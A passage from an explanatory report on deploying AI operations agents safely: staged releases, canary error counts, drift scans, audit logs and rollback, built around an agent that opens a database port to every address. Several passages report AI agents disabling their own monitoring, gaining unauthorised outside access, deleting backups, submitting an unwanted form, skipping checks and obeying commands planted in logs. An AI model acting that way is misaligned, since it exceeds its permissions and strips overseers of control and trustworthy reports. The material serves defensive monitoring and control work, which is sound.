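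Shadow running uses real incidents, but only a few of them. Microsoft's suggested two to four weeks of observation might give the shop ten incidents, and an agent that handles all ten correctly could still have a failure rate of 26%. Shadow running also shows only the first repair the agent proposes, because the agent never learns whether that repair would have worked. In SREGym, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.82 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.88 when it was right. An agent may try a drastic change only on its third or fourth attempt, so the operator also needs replica tests.

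Engineers who review the proposals should also look at how the agent reached them. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025), which proposes a way to assess cloud agents, warns that an agent can appear to perform well while it violates policies or skips checks. An agent that guessed the right address range without looking it up may guess wrong next time.

An agent should lose permission to act alone faster than it gains it. After one unintended weakening of security, that type of action should immediately require human approval again, however good the agent's average is. The operator should write this rule down before the trial starts, because it is easy to explain away a single failure afterwards. A corrected agent needs to pass tests with new faults, because the 1% bound no longer holds if the operator keeps adjusting the prompt until the agent passes the original 300 runs.

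People make unsafe changes too, so an operator might reasonably require only that the agent do no worse than the staff. Checking this means giving engineers the same tests as the agent. Fu and colleagues cite one such comparison, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

Published evidence for the highest stage is missing. Bilal and colleagues examined 13 operations systems built on language models, and none had been tested on the whole sequence of proposing a change, verifying it independently, executing it and rolling it back.

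### Retesting after an update

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions. In InfraBench, Claude Code's average score ranged from 52.6% with Sonnet 4.6 to 89.2% with Fable 5. SRE-Marathon tested an agent that retrieves telemetry and writes one plan at a time. Users had 50% more disruption than if the agent had done nothing when it ran Kimi K2.5, and slightly less when it ran GPT-5.6 Luna.

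A model that performs better overall can still do worse on a particular task. In Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0% of runs and the older Opus 5 passed 35.7%, but on one task involving failed messages, the newer model passed 3 of 15 runs and the older one passed 9. With 20 tasks, a gap like that could be due to chance, but an operator whose live system often has that fault would still want to know about it before switching models.

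The prompt also affects how an agent performs in tests. In Shah's tests, GPT-4o often obeyed planted commands when the prompt let it fix problems, but never when the prompt told it only to report them. Adding a few words about restoring service quickly could therefore invalidate a good test result.

After any such update, the agent should return to human approval until it has passed the tests again. Running the old and new versions on the same faults makes a new weakness easier to spot than comparing two averages. The operator also has to know when the model changes, and should therefore avoid services that choose a model automatically. Gao and colleagues excluded these services because the provider can switch models without notice.

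Some agents change without an outside update. The system built by Li and colleagues writes new repair instructions for itself after each incident it resolves. If it fixed the shop's outage by opening the port, it could save that repair and reuse it. The operator could freeze these instructions between tests, or have a person review each new one before the agent may act on it alone.

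## Releasing changes in stages

Even an agent that has passed its tests will sometimes make a bad change. Operators can limit the damage by applying each change to a small part of the live system first and extending it only if nothing goes wrong. They can also measure how the change affects real traffic, which they can't do in a digital twin.

### Canaries, waves and waiting periods

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its guide to running large services, defines a canary release as a partial, time-limited deployment that engineers evaluate before going further. The part of the service with the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. If a faulty version makes 20% of the requests it handles fail, releasing it to 5% of traffic limits the failures to 1% of all requests. That 1% may look like ordinary noise, so Google recommends measuring the canary and the control separately.

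Most incidents at Google start with a new program version or a configuration change, and a canary can catch problems in both. The navigation service Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud.

AWS (2021) described its release process in a submission to NIST, the US standards agency. AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into isolated groups of data centres called Availability Zones. A typical release spreads through the regions and zones in waves.

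| Stage | Where the change goes | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One box, at the start of each wave | One server or container, with at most about 10% of local requests | 1 hour |
| First wave | A quiet region, one zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Second wave | A busy region, one zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| Later waves | Several regions in parallel | 2 to 4 hours each |

The whole release takes four or five business days. The waits, which engineers call "bake time", exist because some faults appear only under heavy load or after many requests. The pipeline may also wait for a set amount of traffic, such as 100 requests to a particular operation.

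Engineers don't watch most of these releases. The pipeline monitors alarms for errors, slow responses, overloaded machines and failed health checks. If an alarm fires, the pipeline stops the release and restores the previous version. The single box has its own alarms because its errors would barely affect the regional totals. AWS applies the same process to infrastructure and configuration changes.

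An agent that repairs outages doesn't fit this process well. AWS's pipeline blocks new releases while a serious alarm is active, because another change could make the problem worse. Developers can override the block to fix an outage, but a repair agent would need the override nearly every time, since an alarm is usually active when it works. The alarm that should stop a bad repair would also be on already, so the pipeline would have to detect one by comparing the repaired part with the rest of the system.

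### Counting errors in a canary

Suppose 0.1% of the online shop's requests normally fail. In 10,000 canary requests, there would normally be about 10 errors, and a fault that doubles the error rate would produce about 20. Both numbers typically vary by three or four errors either way by chance, so the operator has to choose how many errors should stop the release.

| Stop the release at | Chance of stopping a good change | Chance of catching the doubled rate |
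|---|---|---|
| 15 errors | 8% | 90% |
| 17 errors | 3% | 78% |
| 20 errors | 0.3% | 53% |

These figures assume that errors are independent. Real errors often come in bursts, which would cause more false stops.

More traffic makes the choice easier. With 100,000 canary requests, the expected counts are 100 and 200, and a limit of 150 would almost always lead to the right decision. But a shop with 20,000 requests a day and a 5% canary needs ten days to collect 10,000. A small company can enlarge the canary or settle for catching only severe faults, such as a change that breaks 20% of requests, which is obvious after the first hundred.

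The canary needs a separate error count. If the 10,000 requests are 5% of the shop's traffic, doubling the canary's error rate raises the total from about 200 errors to 210, which nobody would notice.

### Why an open database port passes

Suppose the shop has several copies of its database, each with its own firewall, and applies the agent's 0.0.0.0/0 rule to one copy as the canary. The release continues whether the shop is working or down. If the shop is working normally, the canary still has about 10 errors in 10,000 requests, because opening the port breaks nothing for customers. If the shop is down, the canary has far fewer errors than the control, because only the opened copy is reachable.

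A stranger's connection to port 5432 bypasses the website, so it isn't among the 10,000 requests, and a longer canary would not reveal it. The example alarm that AWS published for a service has nine conditions, which cover errors, delays, health checks, and processor, memory and disk use, but not who can connect.

A small canary also limits a leak much less than it limits an outage. Google's calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the share of traffic that receives the change, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. If the exposed copy of the database contains every customer record, an intruder can take all of them. Bake time makes this worse because a 12-hour wait leaves the copy exposed for 12 hours. Tests for unintended access should therefore run as soon as the first stage goes live.

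### Tests that must fail

During a live release, an operator can reuse two checks from the replica tests (trying to connect from outside and comparing access) and add a third, sending a request without a login. These checks give the pipeline information that error rates don't.

| Test | Safe result | Result with the port open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to port 5432 from outside the shop's network | No connection | A connection |
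| Ask for a customer record without logging in | A refusal | A refusal, if the password check works |
| Compare who has access before and after the change | Only 10.0.2.0/24 gains access | Every address gains access |

One unexpected success is enough to stop the release, so these tests don't need thousands of requests. The test without a login would detect the open port if it were sent directly to the database from outside, but not if it went through the website. Even a password prompt would prove that the database is reachable. The direct test also shows whether a stranger would need a password at all.

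The machine that runs the outside connection test should also connect to the public website, and that connection must succeed. Otherwise, if the machine lost its own network connection, the failed test would look just like a closed port. The test also covers only one source address. If the agent reopened the port to a former contractor's address range, a probe from elsewhere would still fail, and only the comparison of access would reveal the mistake.

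Leaving responses with status codes from 400 to 499 out of a canary's error count is a common way to reduce false alarms, but it can hide this kind of fault. Web servers send these codes when something is wrong with the request, such as a missing login (401) or a page that doesn't exist (404). Google suggests excluding them because visitors cause many of them by following bad links. But if a release accidentally removes a login check, requests that should be refused succeed, and the error count stays the same or falls.

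Google's way to catch missing pages is to request specific addresses from outside and check the response. The shop could do the same with pages that require a login. AWS runs tests before release that send invalid input and check that an error comes back. It also advises customers to inspect the security of live systems after changes and at regular intervals, and to compare the permissions each program has with the ones it uses.

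### When one rule covers everything

A canary needs the old and new versions to run side by side. The shop in the original example has one database behind one firewall rule, so a new rule applies to all of its data at once. Permissions can have the same problem. If twenty programs share a role, a change to the role's policy affects all twenty.

Some of these changes can still go out gradually. The shop could admit one new application server, check that it connects, and then admit the rest of 10.0.2.0/24. An operator could copy a shared role, change the copy, and move programs to it one at a time. Both methods take more work than editing the existing rule or role, and an agent told to end an outage quickly has little reason to choose them unless the pipeline requires it.

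When even this is impossible, the operator can only compare the system before and after the change. Google warns that such comparisons are risky because traffic differs between Sunday and Monday regardless of the release. Those differences affect error rates and delays, but they don't change who may reach the database, so comparing access works even for a change that nobody can stage.

A permission change can also have effects far from the system it covers. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had a global outage of about two hours and ten minutes that began with a change to a database's permissions (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). A faulty file for detecting automated visitors then went to the whole network at once.

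### A security fix that bypassed the stages

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a critical flaw in React, widely used software for building websites. It had to inspect larger requests, so it began raising a memory limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. It released this change gradually, according to its account of the December 5 outage (Cloudflare, 2025).

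During the release, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new limit. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a global configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds. They had used this kind of switch before, but never on a rule that runs other rules. Software on many of the servers then tried to read the missing result of the skipped rules and returned errors.

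The outage affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served and lasted about 25 minutes. The change took effect at 08:47 and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led engineers to declare an incident at 08:50, so even an instant response would have come too late to limit the spread. The waiting periods between stages therefore have to be longer than it takes to detect a fault.

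Nearly every request to the affected websites failed, so a canary would have needed only a few hundred requests to reveal the problem. If the first stage had covered 1% of each group of servers, about 0.28% of traffic would have failed instead of 28%.

In Cloudflare's account, which doesn't involve an AI agent, the change that seemed harmless caused the outage. An agent could make the same misjudgment, so the release path should depend on how many systems a change can affect, not on how important the agent thinks it is.

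Before these outages, Cloudflare released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes everywhere at once. *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that instant global changes are rarely necessary, and that the company's access controls slowed the recovery by keeping engineers from the tools they needed. *Code Orange* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company had built a system that releases most internal configuration changes gradually, checks the results and automatically reverses bad changes. It had also created emergency access routes for 18 important services. These routes should shorten outages, but operators need to protect them carefully because they bypass normal restrictions.

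Gradual release is much weaker without an automatic stop, as a third Cloudflare outage showed. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up program that was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to use. A mistake in the program's request returned every block instead. In 50 minutes, it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer stopped it. Because the program worked slowly, the other three-quarters were not withdrawn, but nothing checked the results between steps.

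The clean-up program was part of the effort to replace risky manual work with safer automation. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that halts changes that are too fast or too broad. Operators could put the same limit on an agent. This limit would have helped against a mass deletion, but not against the single edit that opened the shop's port.

### Automated processes that conflict

Staging assumes that the pipeline is testing one change at a time. The failure of DynamoDB, AWS's database service, in October 2025 came from several automated processes acting on the same settings. DynamoDB depends on DNS, the system that translates a service's name into the addresses of its machines. One program, the Planner, regularly writes new lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them independently, so that the service can survive the loss of one copy. AWS's *Summary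 of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan to every address and began deleting old plans.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every machine's address.

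The first Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the program acted. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers restored the DNS records by hand about two hours and 40 minutes after the failure began. Problems starting new servers continued until the following afternoon.

A canary release of either program would probably not have revealed the fault, because each did its job and the two conflicted only under a rare combination of delays. AWS switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the timing problem and add protection against incorrect plans.

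Two agents could create a security hole in the same way. Suppose the shop's database port is open to everyone. A repair agent copies the firewall rules to add an unrelated one. Meanwhile, a security agent closes the port. The repair agent then writes back its whole set of rules, including the old rule that reopens the port. Its edit looks harmless when compared with its own copy, because the port was already open there.

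The pipeline has to check that the rules are current when it applies a change. It can record which version an agent read and reject the edit if anyone has altered the rules since. A person's approval can go out of date for the same reason, so it should apply only to the version that person saw.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of outages hit US banks, airlines and government systems. AI models had been finding software flaws much faster than before, and companies were rushing to install the patches. Some officials and executives linked the outages to this rush, but the causes given so far vary widely.

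| What failed | Cause given | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand | Microsoft |
| US flights | New cables flooded an older network system with data | US officials |
| JPMorgan Chase's online services | A "software bug" | The bank |
| Several Apple services | An internal update | Apple |
| A communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Badly implemented patches | A senator's office and unnamed sources |

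The claim about patches came partly from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, who linked them to the NSA and banking outages in comments reported in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had given Congress the same explanation. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that Brian Moynihan, the bank's chief executive, later blamed real-time AI cybersecurity patching for recent banking problems.

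Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these outages were separate and associated with maintenance and technical changes. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) also quotes Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor, as saying that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond the general claim about patches.

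Clayton's statement is compatible with the one from Warner's office. Several companies could have rushed their patches independently and had unrelated failures. But patching can't explain the whole series, because the flight disruption began with a cable replacement. For the banks, the explanation is plausible and a named executive supports it, but there is no detailed technical account to back it up yet.

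No source shows that AI agents installed any of the patches. "AI patching" could mean that AI found the flaws, wrote the fixes or applied them, and from the available details, people appear to have done much of the work. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws found by an Anthropic model. These cases therefore provide evidence about outages after hurried changes, but little about autonomous agents or new security holes.

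The Microsoft outage also shows that a waiting period can end before a defect causes harm. Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to a defect in a configuration that its email service used, which caused trouble only when three ordinary conditions coincided. A gateway fix involved in the outage had been rolling out for more than three months without observed harm, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026). A release that waits four or five days would have finished long before the outage.

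### Patch quickly or release slowly?

A security patch that goes through every stage leaves part of the system vulnerable for days. An attacker needs only one unpatched server, so the danger lasts until the final wave. A patch that goes everywhere at once can cause an outage everywhere at once. The two risks can be compared by their expected cost:

expected cost = (chance of a faulty patch × cost of the outage) + (chance of a break-in before patching ends × cost of the break-in)

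Most published flaws seem to pose little immediate danger. According to figures from the security company VulnCheck, attackers were known in 2026 to have exploited 1,363 of 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, or about 1.4% (Reuters, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

That percentage is only a starting point for a rough estimate of the chance that an attacker will use a given flaw against the shop this week. Some attacks go unnoticed, recently disclosed flaws have had less time to attract attackers, and the shop doesn't run most of the affected software.

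Suppose a break-in would cost the shop $500,000, a full outage $20,000, and an outage limited to the canary $1,000. Each patch has a 2% chance of being faulty. A five-day release catches every faulty patch in the canary, while a two-hour release catches 80% of them. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw somewhere, the shop has a 1% chance of a break-in over five days. For a flaw with no known attacks, the chance is about 0.014%, which is that 1% multiplied by VulnCheck's 1.4%.

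| Flaw | Patch everywhere at once | Two-hour release | Five-day release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known attacks | $400 | $97 | $88 |
| Attackers already exploiting it | $400 | $179 | $5,020 |

All the inputs except VulnCheck's percentage are invented, but the comparison shows how the chance of a break-in affects the decision. For a flaw that attackers are already using, five days is far too long. For the other flaw, the slow release is only $9 cheaper, and a rise of about 13% in the chance of a break-in would make the two-hour release cheaper. AI tools that help attackers exploit new flaws sooner could easily cause a rise of that size.

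Patching everywhere at once is the most expensive choice for the ordinary flaw, and for the dangerous flaw it costs more than twice as much as the two-hour release. It becomes the cheapest choice only if the chance of a break-in over five days exceeds about 3.6%, for instance during a widespread attack on the software the shop uses.

Outages could also become more common simply because there are more patches, even if each is as reliable as before. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys published in The Straits Times. If each fix had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a serious failure, 1,200 fixes would have a 70% chance of causing at least one. The real risks aren't independent, because vendors bundle many fixes into one update. An operator that patches exploited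 flaws first can leave more time to test the other fixes.

AWS handles urgent security fixes much like the two-hour release, sending the change through every stage but with shorter waits. AWS's most senior engineers review the code and the urgency, the team keeps the change as small as possible, and people watch the release. Another option is to block the attack temporarily while the full patch goes through the normal stages. Cloudflare was doing this for its customers when it caused the outage of December 5, so a temporary block needs a canary too.

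An agent can prepare the patch and estimate how urgent it is, but it shouldn't be able to shorten the waits itself. Otherwise, an attacker who plants a false emergency in the logs could get a harmful change released to the whole system within minutes.

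## Monitoring live changes and reversing them

Some unsafe changes will pass testing and staged release and reach the whole live system. The harm then depends on how quickly someone notices and how much can still be undone. Suppose the online shop's agent opens the database port to every address at 21:14, and no earlier check stops it.

### A record of each change

An engineer who investigates the change later needs enough information to reconstruct it.

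| What to record | Entry for the shop's change |
|---|---|
| Identity | The repair agent's own role, with its model and prompt version |
| Request | Alarm for database time-outs at 21:09 |
| Evidence read | 40 log lines and the current firewall rules |
| Command | Replace source 10.0.1.0/24 with 0.0.0.0/0 on TCP 5432 |
| Approval | None, because the agent's policy didn't require one |
| State before | Only the old application range could connect, and the shop was down |
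| State after | Every address can connect, and the shop works |

The agent needs its own identity so that the cloud provider's log doesn't attribute its commands to an engineer. A list of the evidence the agent relied on lets an investigator check whether an outsider wrote the log lines that led it to make the change. Without a record of the earlier state, nobody can be sure what to restore.

The system should also count how often the agent uses each approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research showing that agents can carry out one approved action several times when they retry a task or resume after a crash. If an engineer approves opening a port for a single test, a restarted agent should not be able to open it again a week later.

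The program that runs the agent should write these records, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The cloud provider keeps its own log of the commands it receives, which can be compared with the agent's records. If a command from the agent's role has no matching agent record, the agent can send commands in a way that nobody is monitoring.

### State-transfer auditing

A log of commands shows what an agent did, but the cause may lie in how information reached the model. In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia proposed recording those movements too. They call the code that runs between model calls the harness. It assembles the model's input, shortens old history, saves memories, passes work to other agents and restores an earlier state after a failed attempt. Each of these movements is a state transfer, and a transfer can go wrong in three ways:

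- It can let in unchecked content, such as a planted log entry.
- It can lose something in a rewrite. When an agent's history gets too long, the harness often replaces it with a summary. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. An instruction never to open the database to outsiders could vanish this way.
- It can restore a state incompletely. The harness may undo a failed repair while the model's server keeps stored computations from the abandoned attempt. In another study they cite, these leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

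Under the proposal, the harness writes a record at every transfer. The record shows where each piece of text came from, how far to trust it, which checks ran and which approval was in force. An investigator can then trace a bad command back to the summary that dropped the instruction.

Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 runs. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained a planted fault of one of six kinds.

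| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks too | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The fixed checks compare things like identifiers and hashes (short codes computed from a text, which change if the text does). They missed only cases where a summary dropped a constraint but kept every identifier.

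The records were designed to capture the kinds of faults that were planted, so the high scores are unsurprising. They show that the records contain the necessary information, but not how often the method would work on a real system. Shah and Kathrotia say the method still needs testing with live models on production infrastructure.

The shop's mistake might not appear as a transfer fault, because the agent read accurate logs and remembered its instructions but still chose a bad address range. Complete transfer records would help an engineer understand that choice, but the alarm would have to come from a rule about the command or a check of the live system.

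The records add too little overhead to justify skipping them. Writing one took a median of 12 to 82 microseconds, depending on the transfer, and a thousand take up about half a megabyte. The full text they point to takes up far more space and may contain customer data, so the operator has to restrict who can read it.

### Logs and monitors beyond the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake, perhaps without meaning to. It might delete old logs to free disk space, and it could also switch off an alarm that keeps interrupting a repair. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers an OpenAI report of agents weakening their own safety monitoring.

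The operator should therefore send the records to a separate cloud account where the agent's role can add entries but can't change or delete them. The same restriction should cover the monitoring rules, the alarm thresholds and the channel that delivers alerts, because a complete log is little use during an incident if the agent can turn off the alerts. When Alibaba's ROME agent opened its tunnel, the warning came from the cloud firewall.

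Shah and Kathrotia also recommend a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. If someone alters record 50, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 51, which reveals the tampering but doesn't prevent it. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash, so the operator should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else. Shah and Kathrotia's threat model excludes an operator who can rewrite the store. They also don't solve the problems of actions through routes that the harness doesn't log and attackers who flood the log with entries.

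### Drift checks and repeated scans

At 21:14 the shop's running firewall stopped matching its Terraform file. The shop can detect this drift by running Terraform's plan step on a schedule without applying any changes. A check at 02:00 would show that the file declares 10.0.1.0/24 but the firewall allows 0.0.0.0/0. If an engineer reads the result at 09:00, the port will have been open for almost 12 hours.

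A drift check detects differences, some of which are harmless or even necessary. If the agent had made the narrow repair by direct command, the drift report would look much the same, with 10.0.2.0/24 as the unexpected range. Some operators reverse drift automatically, which would bring back the shop's outage.

The operator also needs to repeatedly check the live system against security rules, such as the list of address ranges that may reach port 5432. The table compares both methods with a third, trying to connect from outside.

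| Situation | Drift check | Scan against approved ranges | Connection attempt from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the port by direct command | Reports a difference | Reports a violation | Succeeds |
| An engineer later copies 0.0.0.0/0 into the file and applies it | Finds nothing | Reports a violation | Succeeds |
| The agent makes the narrow repair by direct command | Reports a difference | Finds nothing, if the list is current | Fails |
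| The agent opens the port, but the database has no public address | Reports a difference | Reports a violation | Fails |

The second row is the most dangerous case for a team that relies on drift checks. Once the unsafe rule is in the file, the file and the firewall match, so the check reports no drift.

Drift checks also miss anything that Terraform doesn't manage. If the agent makes a temporary copy of the database with a public address, the copy won't appear in the plan, but it would appear in a scan that lists every database in the account.

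The scan's timing largely determines how long a hole stays open. If unsafe changes happen at random times, a daily scan finds them after 12 hours on average and an hourly scan after 30 minutes. A scan that starts whenever a firewall rule or permission changes could send an alert within minutes. Scheduled scans are still necessary because access can also widen without a new rule, such as when someone gives a private database a public address.

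### How many alerts are false?

Harmful changes are rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes, 5 of which are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of harmful changes and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alerts = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About one alert in 23 flags a harmful change. The monitor also has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five harmful changes, assuming it detects each one independently.

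| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4.3% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.0 | 100 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 90% | 29.3% | 4.5 | 2,929 | 0.15% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level greatly changes what the engineers see, whereas improving detection from 90% to 99% has little effect. The 29.3% in the last row comes from a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, in which a monitor replayed the logs of existing agents. It flagged that share of harmless runs because the logs lacked the approvals and timestamps needed to distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Better records can therefore reduce false alarms without changing the monitor's rules.

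Shah and Kathrotia measured a 0.0% false-alarm rate in their own test, but the test included only 120 harmless runs. The true rate could still be about 2.5%, or 250 false alerts in 10,000 changes.

Whether 100 false alerts are too many depends on how quickly the agents make the 10,000 changes. If an engineer spends 15 minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes about 25 hours. That is half an hour a week if the changes are spread over a year. If the agents make 10,000 changes a day, the reviews would occupy more than three full-time engineers, who would soon start closing alerts unread.

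A second automatic check can shorten the list. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alerts and rejects 95% of the false ones. The engineers would then see about four true alerts and five false ones, but overall detection would fall from 90% to 81%. The second check has to use different evidence, or it will repeat the first one's mistakes. For a firewall alert, it could try to connect from outside.

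In 2026, Anthropic searched transcripts for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the supposedly isolated tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in that set.

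Anthropic then ran a broad check on 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The broad check flagged only 1.9% of the transcripts, but that was still 2.3 million for each incident. Anthropic already had a transcript of the January incident, but took about seven months to find it because its first search didn't cover it. The shop could likewise have a complete record of its firewall change and not discover the open port until a customer's data turned up for sale.

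### Undoing a failed repair

Once someone notices a bad change, the obvious response is to put the old settings back. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, made this automatic. Their system, Stratus, was among the agents in the SREGym tests, and its repairs work like database transactions, which either complete or leave no trace:

1. Record the state of the system.
2. Run a repair of up to 20 commands.
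3. Measure how severe the problem is now.
4. Keep the repair if severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undo it and try another.

Severity, μ, is a weighted sum:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service targets, such as a limit on response time, and L is the number of unhealthy machines. A complete crash makes μ infinite. Since Stratus undoes any repair that raises μ, the system should never end an attempt in a worse state than it started in. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression.

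Severity (μ) may rise during a repair attempt. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises μ from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so Stratus keeps the repair. In another, a bad software version raises μ from 15 to 30, so Stratus restores the earlier state.

The guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that an undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each attempt has a limited number of commands. To make exact undos possible, Stratus saves the state of each resource before changing it and restores the saved states in reverse order. It refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is still difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems, and that their rules may miss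 some destructive commands.

The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the system while the agent is working. In a real outage, a second machine may fail while the agent is reading logs, and severity will rise whatever the agent does. An engineer may also edit the firewall by hand during an attempt, and undoing the attempt could then erase that edit.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a related design in which the planning agent can propose only seven types of action, and a small trusted program checks each proposed action before it runs. If the program rejects a proposal, it returns the broken rule to the agent, which can try up to three times.

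### Test results for undo

With GPT-4o, Stratus solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab (69.2%), compared with 46.2% for the next-best agent. On ITBench it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. The ITBench result is weak evidence of repair skill, because Stratus solved eight of the nine with the benchmark's restart shortcut, which Chen and colleagues say might not work on real faults.

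They also measured how much the undo contributes, by removing it.

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab problems solved, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retries helped very little when each one started from the state the last failure had left. Thirteen problems is a small sample and GPT-4o is an old model, but a gap of three to nine is hard to dismiss. There is little evidence from real operations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

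Transactional no-regression would not protect the shop. Suppose every weight is 1, and the outage has set off three alerts and broken one service target, so μ is 4. After the agent opens the port to everyone, the alerts clear and μ falls to 0, so Stratus would keep the repair. The narrow repair would also score 0, so Stratus would not rank it above the open port.

Here too, the operator needs a separate limit on who gains access, because adding a fourth term for unwanted access wouldn't be enough. If that term had a weight of 1, the open port would raise the final score from 0 to 1, well below 4.

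That limit would still apply only at the end of an attempt, so it would miss a port that the agent opens and closes during the attempt. Chen and colleagues call such intermediate states hidden because the other agents don't see them, but someone scanning the internet for open databases could still find the port while it is open.

### What an undo can't restore

Restoring a setting doesn't always reverse its effects.

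| Bad change | How to restore the setting | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| An open database port | Narrow the firewall rule | Copies of customer records |
| An access key saved in a shared file | Delete it from the file | A working key in the hands of anyone who read it |
| A role with too many permissions | Restore the old policy | New accounts or keys that someone created with the role |
| A deleted database | Restore a backup | A gap since the last backup |
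| A form or message sent to someone outside | Nothing to restore | The recipient's copy |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a real example of the last row, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the form by rolling back its own systems. Because such actions can't be corrected later, an operator should require approval before an agent takes them.

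After finding the open port, the shop's engineers should close it, then treat the incident as a possible break-in. Narrowing the rule may leave an intruder's existing connection open, so they should end unfamiliar database sessions. They should also save the logs, look for logins from unknown addresses, and change the database password. If nobody recorded the connections, the engineers can't show that the records are safe and must assume someone copied them.

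An exposed key needs replacing, even if it was visible for only a minute. Deleting it from the current version of a file is not enough, because code repositories keep old versions. Engineers usually create a new key, switch the programs to it, and then disable the old one. If someone is already abusing the key, it is better to disable it immediately and accept a short outage. In either case, engineers should check how the old key was used while it was exposed.

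### Backups the agent can't delete

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the same mistake can't destroy it. PocketOS's agent deleted the backups along with the database. The shop should keep its backups in a separate account, under credentials the agent doesn't have and can't find. The agent may request a new backup before a risky change, but it shouldn't be able to delete backups or shorten how long they are kept. The backup volume Stratus uses for deleted files doesn't meet this standard if the agent can write to it.

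The time between backups determines the most data the shop can lose. With one backup a day, the shop loses up to 24 hours of orders in a deletion, and 12 hours on average. Regular trial restores are just as important, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

Backups can't undo a leak, and they need their own protection because they contain the same customer records. Like a rollback, a restore can reopen a hole that someone has since closed, so the restored system needs access checks before the shop reconnects it.

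### Stopping an agent safely

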